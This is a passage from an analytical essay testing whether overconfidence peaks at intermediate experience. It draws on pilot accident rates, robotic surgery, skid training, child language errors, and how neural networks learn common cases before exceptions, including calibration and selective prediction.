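The effect is only loosely relevant to the overconfidence claim, since the tests did not separate rare cases from common ones. If it describes how people learn, overconfidence would be greatest at the very beginning, which contradicts the claim that it peaks later. *The psychology of being a beginner* (2022) reconciles the effect with the beginner's bubble by distinguishing rank beginners, who know nothing and realise it, from people who have learned a little. But the students without a sheet in Hong and colleagues' experiment were already overconfident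 by 16 points, perhaps because everyone knows something about coughs and fevers.

The John Templeton Foundation's *The Overconfidence Game* describes a study by Han and Dunning of experts in climate science, statistics and investment. The experts were less overconfident than other people on average, but only because they got more answers right. This fits the peak claim, which predicts that overconfidence falls almost automatically once a learner masters rare cases, because the learner makes fewer mistakes.

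One of Dunning's examples suggests how the spillover claim could be true. At 5% interest, compounded yearly, £100 grows to £265 in 20 years. Many people confidently answer £200, because they assume the interest adds £5 every year. Their rule is exactly right after one year and only 25p too low after two. Someone who had dealt only with short loans would have good reason to trust it, and would apply it just as confidently to a long one. Dunning reports that the effect is strongest when people hold systematic misconceptions like this. To test the spillover claim, researchers would also have to vary how much practice people had with short loans.

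### The killing zone

In the 2001 book *The Killing Zone*, flight instructor Paul Craig applied almost the same idea to general aviation (private flying and most other flying outside the airlines). He found that fatal accidents were most frequent among pilots with about 50 to 350 flight hours. The proposed explanation was that these pilots had mastered ordinary flying and become overconfident, but had little experience of rare and difficult events. General Aviation News' *The Killing Zone Updated* (2026) reports that the third edition adds accidents up to 2023 and gives the same range.

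Accident counts are a poor guide to risk because they also depend on how many people are flying. If 10,000 pilots have around 200 hours, 1,000 pilots have around 2,000 hours, and everyone has the same 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident each year, the first group would average ten accidents a year and the second group one. A graph of these accidents would show a killing zone around 200 hours, even though experience made no difference.

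In *Predicting General Aviation Accident Frequency From Pilot Total Flight Hours* (2012), William Knecht of the US Federal Aviation Administration fitted smooth curves to eight sets of accident counts from 1983 to 2011. The counts peaked at low flight hours and had a long tail, and Knecht concluded that the zone might be wider than Craig believed. But this analysis still used counts. Knecht (2015), in *Predicting Accident Rates From General Aviation Pilot Total Flight Hours*, compared accident counts at each level of experience with the number of accident-free pilots. The two graphs had nearly the same shape, with a correlation of .845, so differences in the number of pilots could account for about 71% of the variation in accident counts.

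Accident rates in the 2015 data also depend heavily on the choice of denominator. The data cover serious and fatal accidents between 2003 and 2007 and separate pilots with an instrument rating, which allows them to fly in cloud, from pilots without one. The share of pilots and the rounded rates below are calculated from Knecht's totals.

| | Instrument-rated | Not instrument-rated |
|---|---|---|
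| Pilots | 28,360 | 39,327 |
| Pilots who had an accident | 832 | 1,036 |
| Share of pilots who had an accident | 2.9% | 2.6% |
| Estimated hours flown per year | 7.8 million | 2.6 million |
| Accidents per 100,000 hours | 2.3 | 8.5 |

Instrument-rated pilots look slightly more dangerous per person and almost four times safer per hour, because they fly about four times as much.

Knecht divided pilots into bands of 100 flight hours and calculated the share in each band who had an accident. Some bands at the high end contained only one or two pilots, which made their rates erratic, so Knecht gave more weight to the reliable bands when fitting a curve. Risk seemed to stay relatively high until well beyond 2,000 hours and then level off. Craig's upper limit of 350 hours is therefore probably much too low.

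Even this estimate may be distorted, because it is based on accidents per pilot per year. Knecht argues that bands of equal width control for exposure. But if experienced pilots fly more hours each year, as the figures for instrument-rated pilots suggest, this method will overstate both their risk on any given flight and the length of the danger period.

A long risk period would be consistent with hazards being rare, because many pilots can fly for hundreds of hours without meeting a particular one. But ordinary inexperience would also produce a long decline in accidents. The peak claim also requires an earlier rise, and Knecht's data start at 45 hours because they exclude student pilots. Craig thought that risk was low for students and rose when they began to fly alone, but a simpler explanation for such a rise is that the instructor is no longer in the aircraft. None of these records measures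 confidence, so they provide only indirect evidence about the peak claim and cannot test the other two.

### Complications in surgery

Surgeons can count their errors by case number, which avoids the problem of unknown exposure. Eckhardt, Vaas and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of a Robotic Liver Surgery Program in a Large Municipal Hospital*, followed a German hospital team through its first 54 robotic liver operations. They kept a running total of complications above or below expectation:

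Sₙ = Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ), summed over the first n operations

Here yᵢ is 1 if operation i led to a major complication and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the expected probability of such a complication. The total peaked at operation 27, with about two more complications than expected. Adjusting for the difficulty of each operation moved the peak to operation 29.

The running total climbs for as long as the complication rate is above expectation, so it peaks when the rate falls to the expected level. The researchers write that the rate of major complications peaked at this intermediate stage, but a peak in the total is not evidence of that. The total also has to return to zero at the end, because the expected probabilities come from the same 54 operations. If the risk had fallen in a straight line from 37% at the first operation to zero at the last, the total would still have peaked at operation 27, with an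 excess of 2.5 complications.

Luck could also have produced the hump. Only ten major complications occurred in the 54 operations, and if they had fallen at random, the total would typically have moved about two away from zero at some point. One of the four surgeons had previous experience and took part in every operation, so this was not a team of beginners. Eckhardt and colleagues did not measure the surgeons' confidence, so their results bear on the peak claim only through the timing of errors, which fits a steady decline at least as well as a peak.

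### What skid training does to drivers

Researchers cannot separate overconfidence from inexperience using accident records, but they can use training to change confidence and see what follows. Many courses teach young drivers to handle skids on a closed track. NHTSA, the American road-safety agency, warns that such courses may raise teenagers' confidence more than their ability, citing a Swedish experiment by Gregersen and a Finnish study by Katila and colleagues, both from 1996. It adds that in some studies participants were more likely to crash, or crashed sooner.

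Gregersen randomly divided 53 learner drivers into two groups for a 30-minute session in a car that simulated a slippery road. The first group practised braking and avoiding an obstacle until they were as skilled as possible. The second group did exercises designed to show them that their skill in such an emergency was limited and unpredictable. A week later, the first group rated their own ability higher than the second group rated theirs, but the two groups performed equally well.

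This result supports the overconfidence claim for a rare hazard, since one group was more confident than the other but equally skilled. Without an untrained group, the study cannot show whether the skill course raised confidence, the insight course lowered it, or both. It also does not test the spillover claim, because the drivers practised the emergency itself and not ordinary driving.

Finland made skid training compulsory for new drivers in 1990. Katila and colleagues sent questionnaires to 41,000 novices, half of whom had qualified the year before the change and half the year it took effect. About three quarters replied. Among both men and women, the two groups reported similar numbers of accidents on slippery roads. In a separate survey of 1,300 drivers, those who had taken the new course were more confident in their skills and less afraid of slippery roads.

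The Finnish result fits poorly with the simple view that greater confidence leads to more accidents. The drivers may also have become more skilled, which could have offset any added risk from confidence. Or people who report more confidence on a questionnaire may not drive any faster on ice. Katila and colleagues argue that high confidence need not be dangerous and that what matters is how drivers use their skills. The survey compared drivers who qualified in different years, so differences in winter weather could also have hidden a modest effect in either direction.

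In a later study, *Crash and Citation Records of Young Drivers with Skid Avoidance Training*, Farmer and Wells (2015) followed 2,976 teenagers who had finished a basic course at a Maryland driving school. About half of them, chosen at random, were offered a free 90-minute session on avoiding skids. Teenagers offered the session had 8.7 crashes per 100,000 days, and the others had 8.6 (relative rate 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.34).

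Only 16% of the teenagers who received the offer completed the course, and 1.4% of the others took it on their own. To estimate the effect of the course itself, Farmer and Wells divided the effect of the offer by the difference in attendance:

effect of the course = (T − C) / (p_T − p_C)

T and C are the logarithms of the crash rates in the two groups, and p_T and p_C are the shares who took the course. The difference in attendance was about 0.144, and dividing by it multiplied the uncertainty by about seven. The estimated relative rate was 1.06, with an interval from 0.15 to 7.59, so the course could have prevented most crashes or multiplied them several times. If it had raised each participant's crash rate by 30%, the offer would have raised the group's rate by only about 4%, which was too small for this study to detect.

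Teenagers who took the course had fewer crashes than those who declined it (6.7 versus 9.1 per 100,000 days), but more careful teenagers may have been more likely to sign up. The study included all police-reported crashes, of which skids were presumably a small part, and it did not measure confidence. It therefore tests whether training affects safety, but does not directly test any of the three claims.

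Differences in how much people drive also make it hard to judge the effect of training. Farmer and Wells describe a British experiment in which trained drivers had fewer crashes per person than untrained ones but the same number per mile. Later analyses of an American trial of ordinary driver education found more crashes per person among trained students, who had also got their licences sooner. A course can raise the number of crashes simply by putting people on the road earlier.

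There is fairly good evidence that skid training raises confidence, but these studies do not establish the common claim that it causes crashes. On crashes, NHTSA relies on a 2020 study by Wang, Foss, O'Brien and colleagues, while the Finnish and Maryland studies found no increase. Beanland and colleagues reviewed eight studies and concluded, according to Farmer and Wells's summary, that advanced courses improved car handling without changing crash rates. Skid training could still slightly increase or reduce crashes.

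What a course teaches may matter more than whether it involves skidding. The Maryland session taught drivers to slow down and avoid skids, which makes it closer to Gregersen's insight training than to his skill training. Farmer and Wells cite an Israeli course of this newer kind that made drivers see more risk in speeding, sharp turns and wet roads. They also cite an Australian programme that raised drivers' confidence in avoiding hazards but not in their driving overall, so gaining confidence in one part of driving does not always make drivers more confident in other parts.

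A useful way to test the spillover claim would be to give drivers extra practice on dry roads and then ask them about ice. The nearest human evidence may be an April 2026 study by Cate and colleagues, cited in an Omnicuris article on overconfidence. People expected to perform better in the future when they had learned easier ideas first. A driver who starts on dry roads also learns the easier part first, though easy ideas are not necessarily common ones.

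## Why networks learn the common rule before the exceptions

Neural networks tend to get ordinary cases right before unusual ones, even though training usually mixes the two in random order from the start. The way training works explains much of this. It also suggests how success on common cases could directly raise confidence on rare ones.

A neural network turns an input into a prediction using a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. The loss measures how bad a prediction was. A usual choice is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to the right answer. Training lowers the average loss over all N examples:

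average loss = (1 / N) × Σ −log pᵢ

At each step, the training program calculates the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would change the average loss. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Because the loss is an average, the gradient is one too. If a share λ of the examples are rare cases,

gradient = (1 − λ) × (average over common cases) + λ × (average over rare cases)

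A group that makes up 1% of the data supplies 1% of the terms in the average gradient. When a change would help the common cases and harm the rare ones, training makes that change unless the rare terms are about 99 times larger. At the start, all the terms are about the same size because the network's predictions are equally uncertain for every input. The first steps therefore build a rule that fits the majority, and the network applies it to every input it cannot yet tell apart from the majority.

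### A cue that is right 95% of the time

Suppose a network must sort photographs into water birds and land birds. In 95% of them the background matches the bird, and the other 5% are exceptions, such as a duck in a wood. If the network uses only the background, its confidence c depends on a single weight w:

c = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

Training starts at w = 0, where c is 50%. Each common case pushes w up in proportion to 1 − c, and each exception pushes it down in proportion to c. The net push is

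0.95 × (1 − c) − 0.05 × c = 0.95 − c

At first the common cases push w up with a strength of 0.475 and the exceptions push it down with a strength of 0.025. As confidence rises, the common cases produce smaller errors and the exceptions larger ones. When c reaches 0.95, both push with a strength of 0.0475 and w stops moving. So a group's share of the gradient matches its share of the data only at the start. *Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) proves the general result that the best model using only such a cue has w = log((1 − λ)/λ), which is 2.94 here.

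On 1,000 photographs, this network classifies all 950 common cases correctly and all 50 exceptions incorrectly, each with 95% confidence. Its overall accuracy is also 95%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0. Its rare-case gap is 0.95, almost the largest possible.

In this network the spillover claim is true by construction, because one weight sets confidence on both kinds of photograph and only the common cases push it up. Yet 95% is the correct estimate for anyone who sees only the background. The gap appears because we used the right answers to pick out the exceptions, as with the ideal searcher who misses rare targets. Here, however, the photographs also show the bird, so a better network could avoid these mistakes.

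### Adding a second feature

Suppose the network also learns the bird's shape, which always gives the right answer, and let v be the weight on shape. The log-odds of the right answer are v + w on common cases, where shape and background agree, and v − w on exceptions, where they conflict. The table uses Qiu and colleagues' loss formula for such a network, with w set to minimise the loss for each v.

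| v (shape) | w | Confidence, common cases | Confidence, exceptions | Accuracy, exceptions | Rare-case gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.17 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.076 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 1 | −0.44 | 0.044 |
| 5 | 1.49 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1 | −0.03 | 0.003 |

The gap starts to shrink before the network gets any exception right, because its confidence on the exceptions falls first. The network then gets all of them right at once, when v overtakes w at about 1.8. Real exceptions differ, so a network would learn them at different times. The gap was zero before training, when the network was guessing with 50% confidence, so the peak claim holds here too.

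Expected calibration error (ECE) is zero when the gap is at its worst, and it rises when the network begins to improve, because the errors are no longer averaged together at a single level of confidence. An evaluator who tracked only ECE would therefore become concerned at the wrong time.

The network never stops using the background. Qiu and colleagues found the same in experiments, where networks kept using a strong cue even after learning the true rule. They write that the best w tends to 0 as v grows, but their formula gives a limit of 1.47, half the original value.

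### Why the cue comes first

For the network to learn the background before the shape, the background must be simpler to compute, not just frequently right. Shape is right every time, so at the start the push on v is 0.5, while the push on w is 0.45. If both were equally easy to compute, the network would learn shape slightly faster. Qiu and colleagues show that, in their artificial tasks, the initial gradient shrinks exponentially as a feature becomes more complex.

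Frequency matters more for knowledge that helps only with the exceptions, such as the memory of one particular duck. A weight that affects only 5% of the examples starts with a push of at most 0.025, 18 times weaker than the push on the background.

Learning one cue also slows the learning of others, because the network's loss on the common cases is already low and they contribute little to further learning. Once the network has learned the best background weight, the gradient for shape is only 4λ(1 − λ) times what it would be without the cue. This is 19% with 5% exceptions and 4% with 1% exceptions.

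LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, followed this process from start to finish in a two-layer network. The label depended on whether two inputs differed. A third input, the cue, agreed with the label in all but a share λ of cases, the exceptions. They proved that when exceptions are rare enough, accuracy tends to 100% on common cases and to 0% on exceptions. This remains true after as much training as the network would need to learn the real rule without the cue. The network is also about as confident in its wrong answers on exceptions as in its right answers on common cases.

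With more exceptions, their simulated networks did eventually learn the real rule. LaBonte and Muthukumar derive how long one idealised neuron that has already learned the cue takes to learn the real rule. This intermediate stage should last longer when exceptions are rarer. If the real rule starts with a strength of 0.01, their formula makes the stage about three times as long with 1% exceptions as with 5%, and about 22 times as long with 0.1% as with 5%.

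### Typical examples first

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) provided the best-known early evidence for this order of learning in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*. They trained a network 100 times from different starting points, with one pass through the data each time. The network classified many real examples correctly in nearly every run or incorrectly in nearly every run, so some were consistently easier to learn. When the inputs were random noise, the examples differed in difficulty no more than chance would predict.

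In another experiment, they gave some training examples random labels. Accuracy on new data peaked before the network had fitted its training set, which suggests that it learned the general patterns first and then memorised the random labels. However, these experiments measured how difficult examples were to learn, and an easy example may not be common. *Unleashing Mask* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) also found that an image classifier learned many atypical pictures late in training, and that memorising them made it worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

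### Salmon that fly

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, solved the equations of learning for deep linear networks, which have several layers but can only multiply and add. In one example, a network learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. It learns broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants, before narrow ones, such as birds versus fish. The time it needs for a distinction of strength s is about

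t = (τ / s) × ln(s / ε)

Here τ sets the speed of learning, ε is a small starting value, and s is the strength of a distinction, which is larger for distinctions that account for more of the data. If ε is 0.001, the network takes about 2.7τ to learn a distinction of strength 3 and 6.9τ to learn one of strength 1. Each distinction has almost no effect for a while and then develops quickly, so learning happens in stages.

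Between stages, the network makes false generalisations. Only the canary can fly, so the average over all four items is 0.25. Once the network separates animals from plants, its prediction for both animals rises to 0.5. It then separates birds from fish, and the prediction for the salmon drops to 0. The error for the salmon grew for a time, even though no salmon in the data could fly, because each step was reducing the total error over all items. If 19 of 20 animals in the data could fly, the false prediction for the other one would approach 0.95.

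Saxe and colleagues also prove that a network with only one layer of weights never makes these temporary errors. That network is also trained to lower an average loss, so averaging alone is not enough to cause them. In their setting, the one-layer network in effect has a separate weight for each pairing of an item with a property, so nothing it learns about canaries affects salmon. Learning the common cases changes how a network handles exceptions only where the two share weights.

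### Evidence from misleading cues

Several theoretical papers find the same order with other networks. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) proves that a two-layer image network can learn a misleading cue quickly while barely learning the real feature, so that its accuracy equals the share of cases in which the cue is right. According to *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023), if the majority is large enough, the network's output almost separates common cases from exceptions early in training. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) finds that, at the start of training, learning always slows down on the majority but can speed up on the minority if the cue is strong. This fits the bird example, where the exceptions' share of the gradient grows as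 the network learns the common cases.

The confident errors that the theory predicts also appear in real data. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) examined five datasets with known misleading cues. In one, classifiers looked for fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often drain this fluid with a tube, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube and then fail on untreated patients. In all five datasets, the group with the lowest accuracy had disproportionately many confident wrong answers. In a set of celebrity photographs, the classifier was more likely to be wrong about this group when it was more confident. The study tested finished models, so it cannot show whether the errors were worse earlier in training.

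### Children who say "goed"

Children learning English also apply a common rule to its exceptions, saying "goed" or "comed", often after months of saying "went" and "came". In *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), Marcus and colleagues analysed 11,521 past-tense uses of irregular verbs by 83 children. The errors first appeared when children began to add "-ed" to regular verbs reliably. The median error rate was 2.5%, and children made fewer errors on verbs whose irregular forms their parents used more often.

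Hein, Driemel and colleagues (2024), in *Errors of multiple exponence in child English*, found a similar rate in a much larger sample of 103,590 past-tense forms. Errors like "eated" made up 1.7% and errors like "ated" 0.4%. The first kind peaked at about 2% between 30 and 40 months of age and had almost disappeared by 100 months. But they searched only for verbs among the 100 most frequent, where we would expect the fewest errors.

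Error rates are much higher for rarer verbs. In *A Dense Corpus Study of Past Tense and Plural Overregularization in English* (2004), Maslen, Theakston and colleagues recorded about a tenth of one boy's speech from age two until three years and two months, then one week of each month until he was almost four. His overall error rate was 7.8%, but it reached 43.5% in one set of recordings shortly before he turned three. Across the whole period, it averaged 23% for verbs recorded fewer than 10 times and under 2% for those recorded at least 100 times. They also report Maratsos's reanalysis of another boy's speech, in which the error rate was 3.6% overall but 54% on the rarest verbs. In *More overregularizations after all* (2000), Maratsos argues that low overall rates hide substantial periods of error in three children. An average over all verbs hides failures on rare ones, just as ECE does in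 the bird example.

"Goed" is harder to explain by rarity, because "went" is very common. Maslen and colleagues recorded a boy who had used "went" correctly 21 times on tape before his first "goed". His mother had used it 1,040 times by then. Over the next two months he said "goed" 11 times and "went" 35 times.

*The Dynamics of Quasiregular Neural Learning* (2026) reports that networks can partly learn exceptions, slip back towards the dominant rule and then recover. A network that simply learned the rule first and the exceptions later would never show that early success. Children's progress may be less tidy. *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018) describes earlier work in which children alternated between right and wrong forms of many verbs, instead of getting worse at all of them together.

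Researchers disagree about whether children learn the way networks do. Marcus and colleagues found that errors such as "goed" did not increase with the number or proportion of regular verbs that children heard or used, which is evidence against a simple network explanation. They proposed that children store irregular forms in memory and apply a separate rule when they fail to recall one. Maslen and colleagues found a link between errors and the balance of regular and irregular forms, but in only one child. Both the network explanation and the memory-and-rule explanation predict more errors on rare verbs. Neither study measured confidence, and a child who says "goed" may be quite unsure of it.

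### Where the account fails

Rare cases may look different enough from common ones for a network to learn them separately. If all the exceptions in the bird example were infrared pictures taken at night, the network might process them with weights that the daytime pictures hardly affect. It would learn them slowly, so its accuracy on them would be poor. But nothing would push its confidence towards the wrong answer, so the rare-case gap could stay small.

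Changing the balance of the data also weakens the effect. If exceptions made up 20% of the training photographs, the background-only network would settle at 80% confidence, and at 50% it would ignore the background. LaBonte and Muthukumar note that discarding common cases should therefore slow the learning of the cue. Jones and colleagues trained models to do well on their worst group, which made accuracy similar across groups and greatly reduced the disparities, but this method requires someone to label the groups in advance. Rebalancing can also make a network underconfident. A background-only network with 80% confidence would be 15 points underconfident on ordinary photographs, where the background predicts the correct label 95% of the time.

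The stages can also overlap. When Qiu and colleagues used a cue and a real rule that were both built from simpler parts, networks learned the two at the same time. Some training methods look for exceptions among the examples a network gets wrong early on, and these worked poorly in such cases. If a network has no clear period of relying on the cue alone, there is less reason to expect a sharp peak in overconfidence.

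Finally, the gap may never close. With an endless supply of fresh examples, Qiu and colleagues' networks eventually learned the real rule even when the cue was right 99% of the time, but they did worse with limited data. A network can also fit its few exceptions by memorising them. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) found that a small set of neurons was critical for exceptions in the training data, and that interfering with those neurons hardly changed accuracy on the majority examples. Once a network has memorised every training exception, almost no loss remains to make it learn the real rule, and it may be just as overconfident about a new exception, such as another duck in a wood.

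## Calibration and abstention during training

Training can keep raising a network's confidence after it gets every training example right, because more confidence in a right answer always lowers the loss. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. It is 0.11 when p is 0.9 and 0.01 when p is 0.99.

The easiest way to raise confidence is to make the weights larger. In a network with two categories, confidence is 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), where m is the log-odds of the answer the network picks. Doubling the weights in the last layer doubles every m without changing any answers. The table shows the effect for an invented network with m = 2 for every input. The network is right on all its training examples, 95% of new common cases and 40% of new rare ones.

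| Scale of last layer | Confidence | Training loss | Confidence minus accuracy, common cases | Rare-case gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.127 | −0.07 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.03 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

The rare-case gap is large from the start and grows by another 12 points, although the network learns nothing new about rare cases.

Wrong answers in the training set limit this growth, because more confidence in a wrong answer raises the loss. Let cᵢ be the confidence in training answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The loss is lowest at the scale where

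Σ mᵢ × (cᵢ − yᵢ) = 0, summed over the training examples

Overconfidence in some answers then balances underconfidence in others, with more weight on answers that have larger log-odds. A network that still makes training errors can therefore be well calibrated on its training set as a whole but badly overconfident on the rare cases, as in the example of a cue that is right 95% of the time. Once the network answers every training example correctly, every term in the sum is negative and no finite scale satisfies the equation, so confidence keeps rising as long as training continues.

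### Overconfidence late in training

Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues (2022), in *The Calibration Generalization Gap*, tracked a small image network as it learned to tell cars from trucks in 10,000 pictures. For roughly the first 1,000 training steps, its expected calibration error (ECE) was below 0.05 on both the training pictures and new ones, even though it got more than 20% of the new ones wrong. Then most of its confidence values rose above 0.9, and its ECE on new pictures climbed while its error rate on them was still falling. By step 4,032, its ECE on new pictures was close to its error rate, as happens when a network's confidence is nearly 1 for every picture.

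Carrell and colleagues define the calibration generalisation gap as the difference between a network's expected calibration error on new data and on its training data. In the architectures they tried, this gap stayed smaller than the difference between the error rates on new and training data. They say this pattern probably has exceptions. A network that received new images throughout training, and so had nothing to memorise, stayed well calibrated.

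This may partly explain overconfidence on rare cases. A network might train on 100,000 different common cases and only 50 rare ones, which it can memorise. If the regularity also holds within each group, the calibration gap can be large on the rare cases but only very small on the common ones. The timing fits the peak claim less well, because the car-and-truck network's overconfidence rose and then levelled off. It would shrink only if accuracy on new pictures improved further.

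Models can also be overconfident without memorising their training data. In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved this for logistic regression, a two-category model with a single layer of weights, even when the data really follow a logistic model and there are many more examples than weights. The model's confidence exceeds its accuracy at every confidence level above 0.5, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n, where d is the number of weights and n the number of examples.

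The reason is that the fitted weights ŵ never match the true weights w* exactly. If θ is the angle between them and Z is a random draw from a standard bell curve, the accuracy at confidence p is the average over Z of

σ( (‖w*‖ / ‖ŵ‖) × cos θ × σ⁻¹(p) + sin θ × ‖w*‖ × Z )

Here σ turns log-odds into a probability and ‖w‖ is the length of a weight vector. Suppose both weight vectors have length 2 and point about 26 degrees apart (cos θ = 0.9). Answers given with 90% confidence are then right only about 85% of the time, because part of what the model uses as evidence is noise that it cannot discount.

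The proof assumes that the number of weights, d, and the sample size, n, are both very large. With few weights and a very large sample, the model is about as likely to be underconfident as overconfident. Regularisation, which penalises large weights, generally reduces the overconfidence. Bai and colleagues also constructed a different kind of model that is underconfident at some confidence levels.

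The theorem treats all inputs alike, but it might also apply to rare cases. If ten weights matter only for 100 rare cases and ten others matter only for 10,000 common cases, d/n is 0.1 for the rare cases and 0.001 for the common ones. If the formula still held within each group, it would predict about 100 times as much overconfidence on the rare cases.

### Calibration and curvature

In *Too Sharp, Too Sure*, Morosini, Gjika and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes. They tracked expected calibration error (ECE) and sharpness, which measures how strongly the loss curves upwards when the weights move in the most sensitive direction. On the training photographs, both started low, rose, peaked at about the same time and fell again.

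Their explanation uses the margin of each example, which is the network's raw score for the right answer minus its highest score for any wrong one. With K classes,

ECE ≤ (K − 1) × average of e^(−margin)

A version of the same average, multiplied by a term for how strongly the weights affect the scores, also limits sharpness. An example with a margin of −3 adds as much to the average as about 400 examples with a margin of +3, so a few confident mistakes can dominate it. Once a network classifies every training example correctly and the margins keep growing, its expected calibration error (ECE) on the training set has to fall.

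This is not clear support for the peak claim, because ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and the fall on training pictures may not carry over to new ones. On new pictures, the correlation between ECE and sharpness was at least 0.96 for three training methods, but 0.15 for a fourth, AdamW, and −0.10 for a fifth, Muon. Networks trained with Muon were almost perfectly calibrated on the training pictures but severely overconfident on new ones. The peak on training data also seems to conflict with the claim by Carrell and colleagues that networks stay well calibrated on their training sets throughout training, although the two studies used different networks.

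These three studies show that overconfidence can grow late in training and that it has several causes. None of them compares common cases with rare ones, so a rise in average overconfidence could come from the common cases, the rare ones or both.

### Answering only when confident

Selective prediction puts confidence to practical use. The predictor answers when its confidence is at least a threshold τ and otherwise abstains. A clinic could let a program report the X-rays it is sure about and send the rest to a radiologist. Two numbers describe the result at each threshold:

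coverage = cases answered / all cases

risk = wrong answers / cases answered

A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage for every possible threshold. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) gives an example from the CIFAR-100 photographs. The network was wrong on 29% of all pictures but on only 6% of the half it was most confident about. If it had ranked the pictures perfectly by confidence, it would have abstained on all its mistakes first, and its risk would have been zero at any coverage up to 71%.

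They measure the quality of a ranking by the area under this curve. Even a perfect ranking leaves an area of 0.048 for this network, because at full coverage it has to answer the pictures it gets wrong. They subtract this minimum to get the excess area. Ranking by ordinary output probabilities on CIFAR-100 gave an excess area of 0.051, so the total area was about twice the minimum.

A good overall calibration curve can hide a bad one for a small group of cases. The next table shows an invented classifier with 950 common cases and 50 rare ones.

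| Threshold | Coverage | Common: wrong / answered | Rare: wrong / answered | Total risk | Risk on rare cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 57 / 950 | 25 / 50 | 8.2% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 83.5% | 16 / 800 | 21 / 35 | 4.4% | 60% |
| 0.95 | 62% | 3 / 600 | 15 / 20 | 2.9% | 75% |

Abstaining can only remove wrong answers, and it reduces those on rare cases from 25 to 15. But the remaining answers on rare cases are less reliable. Three out of four are wrong, so they would mislead a doctor who has learned to trust the program whenever it answers. Rare cases also make up a growing share of the remaining mistakes, from 30% without a threshold to 83% with the strictest one.

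### Five datasets with misleading cues

Jones and colleagues looked for this pattern in the five datasets mentioned earlier. They grouped the examples in each dataset by right answer and misleading cue, and called the group with the lowest accuracy at full coverage the worst group.

| Dataset | Task | Smallest group, as a share of training data | Accuracy on the worst group as coverage falls |
|---|---|---|---|
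| CelebA | Is a celebrity's hair blond? | Blond men, 0.9% | Falls |
| Waterbirds | Water bird or land bird? | Water birds on land, 1.2% | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Is there fluid around the lungs? | Fluid but no support device, 4.9% | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Is an online comment toxic? | Toxic comments that mention Christianity, 0.9% | Mixed |
| MultiNLI | Does one sentence follow from, contradict or leave open another? | Pairs where it follows, with a word such as "never", 0.7% | Rises slowly |

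Average accuracy rose in all five datasets as coverage fell. Even in MultiNLI, where abstaining helped every group, it helped the worst group least. When coverage fell from 100% to 50%, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to 95% on the second worst. The worst group's error rate went from about 1.5 times the second worst group's to five times. The worst group in MultiNLI was not the smallest, so rarity alone does not determine where a classifier fails.

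To judge how much abstaining should have helped, they compared each classifier with an imaginary one that gives the same number of right and wrong answers at each threshold but spreads them over the groups at random. In the invented example above, the strictest threshold keeps 66% of all right answers and 22% of all wrong ones. If it kept those same shares of the right and wrong answers on rare cases, the risk on them would fall from 50% to 25%. Instead, it rises to 75%. All the real classifiers did substantially worse on their worst group than their imaginary counterparts.

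The explanation lies in how confidence is distributed within each group. Jones and colleagues give each answer a signed score, which is its confidence if the answer is right and minus its confidence if it is wrong. (They measure confidence as half the log-odds, so a score of 1 corresponds to a probability of 88%.) At threshold τ, the classifier abstains on scores between −τ and τ. If F(s) is the share of scores below s,

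accuracy at threshold τ = (1 − F(τ)) / (1 − F(τ) + F(−τ))

For a broad family of symmetric distributions, including the bell curve, raising the threshold provably always improves accuracy that starts above 50% and always lowers accuracy that starts below it. The next table applies the formula to bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

| Average score | Accuracy with no threshold | Accuracy with τ = 1 | Coverage with τ = 1 |
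|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84% | 96% | 52% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 68% | 33% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 32% | 33% |

A confidence threshold removes the middle of the score distribution and keeps both ends. If most of a group's scores are negative, the end with the wrong answers is larger. CelebA fits this account, since accuracy on its worst group started below 50%. The account doesn't fit the mixed results in Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, where accuracy on the worst group started above 50% and the scores were skewed towards confident mistakes.

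Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), the remedy mentioned earlier, trains models to do well on their worst group. It made the distribution of scores similar across groups. Accuracy on the worst groups then rose consistently as coverage fell, at about the rate of the random comparison, with small shortfalls in Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The few exceptions in other groups may partly reflect mislabelled data. Jones and colleagues checked 20 of the most confident predictions in two MultiNLI groups whose accuracy had dropped, and 17 of those examples were mislabelled.

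Part of the original disparity arises because the groups are defined partly by the right answer, as they were for the ideal searcher who misses rare targets. But group DRO's success shows that the inputs contained enough information for a model to do much better.

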